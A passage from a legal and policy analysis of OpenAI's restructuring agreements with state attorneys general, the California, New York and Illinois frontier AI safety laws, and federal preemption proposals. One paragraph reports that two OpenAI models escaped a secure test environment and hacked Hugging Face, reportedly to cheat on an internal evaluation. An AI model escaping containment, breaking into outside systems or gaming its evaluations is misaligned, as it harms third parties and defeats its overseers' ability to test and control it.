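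It is also unclear how far the committee's authority extends, because the agreements leave "safety and security" largely undefined. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, pointed out that this could help the committee, because if its members can decide what counts as safety, there is "almost no limit" to the conditions they could put on a release.

The same vagueness would let a cautious committee do very little, or let managers argue that a decision was outside the committee's authority. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in detail, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it. Without that document, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has failed to use a power or never had it.

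### Existing practice, soft verbs and no penalty

Weissman called the deal an attempt "to entrench the status quo", and some of its wording supports that view. The committee "has and will continue to have" authority to halt a release. Its approval right must be "consistent with current practice". OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers, and its executives "will be available" to meet the attorney general.

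A promise to continue an existing practice can still be worth having. The nonprofit's board created the committee's powers and could have voted to remove them. The board must now notify California before materially changing them, and the attorney general can go to court. According to ProMarket's analysis of the first plan, a typical Delaware PBC is accountable only to its own board for how, or whether, it serves the public good. OpenAI must now also answer to two outside officials.

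The protection a "continue" clause offers depends on the practice it preserves. The power to halt a release is specific enough for a judge to enforce, but the promise about teenagers is too vague, so the objection succeeds against that clause. The objection is weaker against the meetings, because OpenAI must also give the attorney general timely information about its operations.

The charter clause is ambiguous. California's memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" the OpenAI Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use. If a rival were close to building AGI safely, OpenAI might argue that it had kept its promise by leaving the charter on its website. The attorney general could reply that the company must also follow those principles. A judge would have to choose between these readings, and the memorandum doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to stop competing.

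The agreements' lack of a penalty for breach is less serious than it looks. Getting a judge to enforce a particular promise should be easier than proving a general breach of duty. An order stopping a major release would probably hurt a company of OpenAI's size more than a fine.

Whitmer thinks shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company could also sue over neglect of the mission, and that they would have a better chance of winning because the safety rule is in the PBC's charter. But most investors with stakes that large bought their shares to make money. The Foundation also owns enough shares to sue, though most of its directors would have to approve a suit over their own conduct.

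Proving a breach would be harder than remedying one. Not For Private Gain called on the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of why the committee approved important releases, but the memorandum does not require them. If directors approved a risky model for commercial reasons and left no record of those reasons, the mission-only rule would be very hard to enforce.

### The dispute over Class N stock

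Critics have raised almost opposite concerns about the Class N stock. One is that the Foundation might give up the stock. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. If the Foundation gave up the stock, it would lose its approval rights over changes to the PBC.

The attorney general would probably get advance notice, because the 21-day rule covers a change of control of the PBC, and giving up the right to choose its directors seems to be one. But the memorandum does not define a change of control or list giving up that right among the events that require notice. If the Foundation gave up the stock without naming a new controlling owner, OpenAI might argue that this was not a change of control.

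Charity law provides a second defense. Directors who gave away such a valuable right for nothing would struggle to show that they had served the charity. They could more plausibly sell it, or argue that giving it up would help the PBC raise money for the mission. The attorney general would then have to persuade a judge to stop them. So the danger is real, but smaller than the wording of paragraph 2 suggests.

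The dispute became more urgent in June 2026, when OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, disclosed that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), as *Fortune* (2026) reported. A month later, Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, both members of EyesOnOpenAI, discussed OpenAI's stock in a *Fortune* commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

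Bracy and Aguilar wanted investors to know how much power the Class N stock gives the Foundation. Because this stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the PBC's board. Public shareholders would then own a company controlled by a charity that had no financial stake in it and was legally required to put its mission ahead of the share price. Bracy and Aguilar asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed these risks in full.

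The memorandum supports their reading, since it ties control to the Class N stock and doesn't require the Foundation to keep a minimum holding of other shares. Such a sale might improve safety, because a Foundation that no longer profited from the PBC's growth would have less reason to hurry a release. But the Foundation would also lose the votes that help it stop other shareholders from removing the PBC directors it appoints.

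Weissman, however, expects the Foundation to side with management and not use the power its stock gives it, which would protect executives from shareholders without making them answer to the charity. In an earlier statement, Public Citizen compared the arrangement to dual-class shares, which let founders keep control of a company after selling most of it.

All of these concerns depend on who sits on the boards. The Class N stock would be a strong check on the company if the directors were independent, but it would mainly protect directors loyal to management from other investors. Not For Private Gain made a similar point about large shareholders such as Microsoft.

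Securities law may make public some information that the 2025 agreements left private. A group of state attorneys general sent the SEC a letter asking it to examine OpenAI's filings for conflicts of interest and executives' transactions, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. But securities law protects investors, and full disclosure would not require the Foundation to keep its stock or use it for safety.

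### Whether 26% was a fair price

The Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms of either the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the exchange was fair.

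A simplified example shows why people disagree. It assumes the caps limited investors to $1 trillion in total, and it ignores the nonprofit's small equity stake under the old structure. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake plus whatever the warrant added. The stake is better for the nonprofit until payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, and the caps are better after that.

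The charity is therefore better off than before if OpenAI has ordinary success, but worse off if AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which is the outcome the charity's mission was written for. Obsolete used one economist's assumptions about the value of AGI to estimate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. At that value, the old caps would have left Microsoft with less than 1% of the total.

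Zvi Mowshowitz argues that control of the company should by itself have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of it. That range is probably too high, because the Foundation kept its right to appoint the PBC's directors and its powers over safety. But it gave up day-to-day authority over everything else, which was surely worth something.

The attorneys general did examine the price. The Delaware Department of Justice had an independent lawyer and its investment bank, and Whitmer says advisers to the attorneys general confirmed that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. Bonta's promise not to object also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" for it, and on OpenAI having disclosed all important facts.

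EyesOnOpenAI used that condition to reopen the question of whether the charity was underpaid, which remains unresolved. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before the IPO, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It argued that evidence from Musk's trial against OpenAI suggested the company had withheld important facts. If Bonta agreed, he could claim that his consent no longer held, but a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had bought shares relying on it.

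The form of the payment may matter more for safety than the amount. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee toward approving releases, because it rewards the Foundation for fast growth. The mission-only rule should exclude this motive, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could still reason that more money for the charity serves the mission. Taylor reasoned this way in general terms when he wrote that OpenAI's success would fund the nonprofit's work.

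### Signs that the structure is working

Not For Private Gain proposed five things to watch during the first year. It said directors who sit on both boards should show how they handle their two sets of duties, and the Foundation should appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise. The Foundation should also have a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC, which would rule out Altman, and the Safety and Security Committee should have full-time staff and outside experts. The paper also asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant, the committee's full powers and a plan for honoring the charter's promise to assist a safer project.

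The agreements require only parts of this: annual training for directors who serve on both boards, a second nonprofit-only director who needs no particular expertise, and a yearly public report whose contents the PBC largely decides. OpenAI could meet all of these requirements and still fail most of the group's tests.

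## The case that safety needs new statutes

The 2025 agreements bind a single company, which signed them because it needed two attorneys general to let a deal go through. Advocates of new statutes want rules that cover every frontier developer, whether or not it needs a state's consent to a deal, and that apply before anyone gets hurt. A consumer protection or nuisance suit usually begins after the harm. A judge then has to use general words such as "deceptive" or "unreasonable" to decide, for example, how thoroughly a company should have tested a model's ability to help design a virus.

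Scott Wiener, a California state senator, has pursued a state AI safety law since 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state board to issue safety guidance and set auditing standards. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also supported the bill.

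The California Legislature argued against relying on voluntary promises in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Major developers had already published safety frameworks, it wrote, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature later adopted nearly the same finding. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's version, he said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

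The argument about timing also has support from researchers. The Assembly committee quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early safety measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The experts were not arguing for state laws in particular, but the dilemma is especially hard for an attorney general, who needs evidence that will convince a judge.

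### What the three laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

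A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

The most useful new power for an attorney general comes from a clause in SB 53 that requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for hacking skills, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Skipping the test is itself a violation of SB 53, so the attorney general would not have to argue, as under a consumer protection statute, that the promise was likely to deceive customers.

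SB 53's weakness is that each company writes the safety framework it must follow. The Assembly committee describes the law as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what a framework must contain. A developer with a vague framework has little to violate, and one with a strict framework can loosen it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore does much more to answer the complaint that older law covers one company at a time than the complaint that older law cannot set technical standards.

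SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act goes further than SB 53 by creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, the closest any of the three states has come to a specialized AI safety regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, this office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and large developers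 must pay its costs.

Illinois added independent audits with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of its published safety documents. The developer then publishes the audit report, with redactions, and sends a copy to the attorney general.

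These audits check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

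| | California memorandum | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | OpenAI | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| In force | October 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Main public documents | Yearly report on progress toward the mission | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus audit reports |
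| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent |
| Who receives the 15-day or 72-hour report | No one | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent safety audit | None | None | None | Yearly |
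| Power to halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | None set; a court chooses the remedy | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office can fine companies that fail to register | Attorney general; the emergency agency can fine companies that fail to register |

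The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Companies already face the duties in California, whatever happens to federal attempts to displace such laws.

The laws would change what happens if OpenAI's testers found that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Under the California memorandum, the attorney general might not hear about it until after the release. Under SB 53, a safety tester who reasonably believed the model posed a specific and substantial danger could report it to the attorney general at once, and OpenAI could not legally retaliate. OpenAI would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it released the model.

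But a worrying test result is not by itself a critical safety incident, so none of the reporting deadlines would apply. None of the three laws lets an official block the model, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. The statutes give officials more information about more companies, but the memorandum provides a stronger way to stop a release, though only at OpenAI.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

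In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom to warn against "a patchwork of state rules". It also lobbied against the bill. On 21 August 2026 the company's global affairs team reversed course, writing in a LinkedIn post that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The post was not addressed to anyone in particular. A week later OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of a different bill, on children's use of companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026, *Senate Bill 1119*).

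A month before the post, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI now wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

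Those amendments would fill a gap. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. Without the amendments, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might count only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, it would not count if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

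OpenAI's request supports the view that voluntary commitments are not enough. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that adopts such safeguards alone risks falling behind competitors that do not, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to prefer a rule that applies to all developers. OpenAI could have offered Bonta the same safeguards as an amendment to the California memorandum, but that would have bound only OpenAI.

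A less flattering explanation came from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and the two motives are compatible. His worry would apply mainly if legislators extended the new duties to smaller companies, since most of SB 53's current duties start at $500 million in revenue.

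The company now favors reaching federal rules through "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard, according to Kim (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24.

### How the bills lost power

California's record only partly supports opponents of relying on statutes, who argue that legislatures are slow. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI lasted about a year and a half, and Newsom signed SB 53 four weeks before Bonta's office signed the memorandum. The delay is longer in Illinois, where developers will not need audits until 2028.

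The stronger objection is that legislators weaken bills to get them passed. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. That last change undercut the main argument for the law, that the state should not have to wait for harm.

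An earlier version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general run incident reporting and update the definition of a large developer, according to the Assembly committee's earlier analysis. Under the final law, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

New York made similar cuts. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also gave the attorney general access to companies' unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will send their safety reports to the new office instead. That office must consider forwarding incident reports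 to the attorney general but does not have to do so. The attorney general can still sue, but may depend on that office to learn of violations.

The new statutes' penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a penalty of at most $1 million. Penalties under the state's consumer protection laws can add up to far more, as they did for Johnson & Johnson. A company that misleads millions of users may therefore owe more under older law, and all three new statutes leave those older claims available.

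### xAI's suit against California

Companies can also challenge a statute in court. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Bonta to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect speech, property and due process.

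Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Bonta answered in July that the law requires only facts that help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). A week later the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief by a free-speech group at Columbia University, defended the public's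 need for such information. The appeal was still at this written stage in late July, with AB 2013 in force.

A win for xAI could endanger parts of SB 53, because that law also makes companies publish information. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets. It may be more vulnerable to the free-speech argument, since a company's assessment of catastrophic risk involves more judgment than a list of datasets and has less to do with helping consumers choose a product. The California memorandum avoids most of this risk because OpenAI agreed to its terms and would struggle to argue that the state had forced it to speak.

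### When enforcement leads to legislation

A middle view is that enforcement and legislation strengthen each other. An attorney general who runs into the limits of an old law can ask legislators to change it, and the new law makes further cases possible.

New York's main consumer protection statute, for example, covered deceptive practices but not unfair or abusive ones, and Attorney General Letitia James proposed a bill to widen it. Hochul signed the final amendments in 2026, expanding the attorney general's power over all three kinds of conduct, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). The amendments to the RAISE Act became law in the same session. New York therefore gave its attorney general broader powers over business in general while sending AI companies' safety reports to a different office. James could use the wider consumer law against an AI company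 that treats its users unfairly without deceiving them, even if the company is too small for the RAISE Act. But the law would be harder to use against a developer whose unreleased model endangers people who have never dealt with the company.

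## The case for national rules over state enforcement

A company trains a frontier model once and offers it nationwide, while each attorney general answers to a single state. Supporters of national rules think Congress should therefore decide how to regulate these models, with federal law displacing state law (preemption). They mostly criticize state AI statutes such as SB 53, but much of their criticism applies at least as well to attorneys general, who can set terms for a company without a vote in any legislature.

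### One product and fifty standards

President Donald Trump made the best-known version of the argument in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which start-ups in particular struggle to follow. Some Democrats also want a single standard. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to create one.

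Attorneys general could create a patchwork of conflicting rules even if no state passed another AI law. Suppose one settles with a chatbot company that agrees to check every user's age against an identity document. Another, worried about privacy, settles with the same company on terms that forbid collecting such documents. Each agreement may be reasonable, but no single chatbot can satisfy both.

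There is little evidence of this problem in frontier safety so far. A developer can mostly comply with the overlapping California, New York and Illinois laws by following the strictest one, and most of the laws' duties do not apply to the start-ups that Trump mentioned. California and Delaware also obtained nearly identical safety terms from OpenAI.

### Rules made by lawsuit

When a federal agency writes a binding rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and explains its decision. An attorney general who sues under a general statute does none of this. The company learns what "unfair" or "unreasonable" means when a judge applies the word to something it has already done. If the case settles, its competitors have to guess from the settlement what the office will expect of them.

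The White House raised a similar concern about federal law in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. In a passage on protecting children, it warned against ambiguous content standards and "open-ended liability" that could cause excessive litigation. Merrill likewise complains that the modern definition of public nuisance is extraordinarily broad. The criticism also applies to the 2025 agreements, because Bonta and Jennings settled the terms in private talks with one company.

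This is a good argument for writing rules in advance, but a state legislature can write them as well as Congress can. SB 53 went through public hearings and amendments, and developers knew their duties before it took effect.

### Political ambition

Many attorneys general go on to run for governor or senator. A lawsuit against a famous AI company brings publicity long before a judge evaluates the claims. Critics worry that this publicity rewards an attorney general for picking a prominent target and announcing a settlement quickly, whether or not the terms make anyone safer.

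There is little evidence that political ambition has driven the AI cases. Elections give attorneys general a motive, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Better evidence would be internal messages about publicity, or a pattern of suits that offices filed before elections and dropped afterward. The negotiations with OpenAI don't fit this explanation well, since Bonta's office spent a year and a half on a deal largely about share classes and board committees. Public letters about children's safety fit it better, because they are popular and easy to send, but a popular complaint can still be correct. The *Texas Tribune* article on the Texas attorney general's use of consumer law against political targets shows that an office could abuse these powers, but not that one has done so against an AI company.

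Moving enforcement decisions to Washington would reduce the number of politicians involved but would not remove politics from enforcement. When the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused the state of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

### People outside the state

The most persuasive argument for national rules is that one state's enforcement affects people who live elsewhere. Texans cannot vote for or against California Attorney General Rob Bonta, but the terms he negotiates with OpenAI affect the models they can use. If a California court delayed a useful model, people everywhere would lose the benefit. California also used the same negotiation to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign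 policy and national security implications".

People in other states also benefit from one state's safeguards, since a virus designed with a model's help would spread beyond California. But a state attorney general has no duty to consider how enforcement helps or harms other states. The federal government can consider both, and it can draw on its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to judge how dangerous a model is.

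This argument is better suited to Congress than to the courts. The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges have inferred that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws burden it too heavily because they are unlikely to deliver the promised safety benefits. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, traces the dispute to two Supreme Court cases and thinks a challenge on these grounds would probably fail against the main frontier safety laws.

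In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court considered an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. It held that a law's burden on commerce must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court held that state laws are generally valid unless they deliberately discriminate against out-of-state businesses. SB 53 treats a developer in San Francisco the same as one in Seattle. To strike it down under *Pike*, a judge would also have to overrule the legislature's view that its safety benefits justify the burden on commerce.

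### From the moratorium to the executive order

In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its budget bill. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee proposed withholding federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The last drafts applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money, and included language meant to exempt child online safety laws. The Senate still rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report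 by the think tank Center for American Progress. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

Trump signed his executive order the next month. A president generally cannot displace state law by order, as Bullock explains, so Trump instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws and declare the states that had them ineligible for some broadband money.
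- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission also received instructions, and in July 2026 it proposed a policy statement against altering AI outputs to comply with certain state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

Of these agencies, only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on 9 January. Jung reported that the Commerce Department had still not published its list in late June. The communications regulator was waiting for that list and has little authority over AI anyway. Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the attempt to achieve it through communications law "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

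Bullock thinks the threat to withhold broadband funding has the most potential to change what states do. More than $21 billion is at stake, and it is unclear whether withholding it would be legal. But the threat is weakest against California and New York, the states that matter most for frontier AI, because they can better afford to lose the money than small rural states can. The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

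### The Justice Department in court

Colorado had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, claiming among other things that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. By mid-July the state had repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

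Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first win, but it is a weak precedent against safety laws. Colorado's governor had also wanted to get rid of the statute. The Justice Department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument about discrimination that would hardly apply to SB 53. An early draft of Trump's order criticized SB 53 by name, but the final version did not.

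In August the department backed another xAI suit, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### The bills of 2026

In its framework for Congress, published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all and opposed creating a federal agency to write AI rules. The technology industry praised both positions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*. A group of Democrats responded the same day with a bill to repeal the December order. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said that the White House wanted to "kill state AI laws without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails" (Law360's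 *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*).

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also released a draft in March, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would displace conflicting state laws. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would instead give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing group. Jung thinks this could implicitly displace state laws by letting federal agencies fill the whole field. That seems doubtful, because the center would help agencies develop voluntary practices, which leave plenty of room for binding state rules.

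Obernolte and Trahan released the most detailed draft on 4 June. Their Great American AI Act would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

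By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

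A bill that let a federal regulator block the release of a dangerous model would make the best case for national rules, because none of the three state laws lets an official stop a release. People who want strong safety rules could reasonably give up SB 53 for such a regulator, but the moratorium offered them nothing in exchange.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing state AI safety rules, so all three state laws still stood.

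| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of AI regulations for ten years | Generally applicable laws, with a few other exceptions |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, "unduly burdensome" AI laws, and penalties on developers for other people's crimes | General consumer, fraud and child-protection laws |
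| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with the bill | Generally applicable laws and stronger protections for children |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Generally applicable laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent unsettled | Not yet public |

### What preemption would leave in place

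SB 53 would be easy to preempt because it explicitly regulates AI developers. Consumer protection, nuisance and charity laws mostly do not mention AI, so a federal law that displaced only "AI laws" would not affect them. To displace them too, Congress would have to bar states from applying ordinary fraud law to one industry, which few politicians want to defend. Courts have also often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it makes that clear.

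Congress can still displace general laws if it uses broad enough language. In 1978 it barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. Attorneys general later tried to use their consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements, under guidelines they had agreed on through NAAG. The Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), even though those statutes did not single out airlines.

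The exceptions in the AI proposals are also less clear than they look. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock 2025) finds little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means. SB 53 almost certainly would not qualify. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify because it bans copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it in response to AI. A court might also have to decide whether an old law still counts as general if it burdens AI companies much more than other companies.

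The White House framework contains a conflict of its own. It would let states enforce general laws against developers but forbid them from penalizing a developer for a third party's unlawful use of a model. If a criminal used a model to help make a virus, an attorney general might bring a nuisance claim against the developer. The first provision seems to allow that claim, but the second seems to prohibit it.

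Charity law is probably the hardest of the three to displace. The California memorandum rests on the duties of a charity's directors and on promises that OpenAI chose to make. If Bonta asked a judge to enforce the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, OpenAI could argue that he was regulating AI development, and he could answer that he was holding the company to its own agreement. He would have some support from *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), in which the Supreme Court dismissed claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let passengers sue over promises the airline itself had made.

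Most of the proposals give state child safety laws some protection, but how much varies. Trump's order bars his advisers from proposing to displace state AI laws on child safety, though Bullock points out that this limit does not apply to the order's sections on lawsuits and funding. The March framework is narrower, since it spares "generally applicable laws protecting children" and does not clearly protect a statute written for chatbots. Blackburn's draft goes further than either by letting states protect minors more strictly than federal law does, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. MultiState reports that states have responded to the order's exception by turning to rules for companion chatbots.

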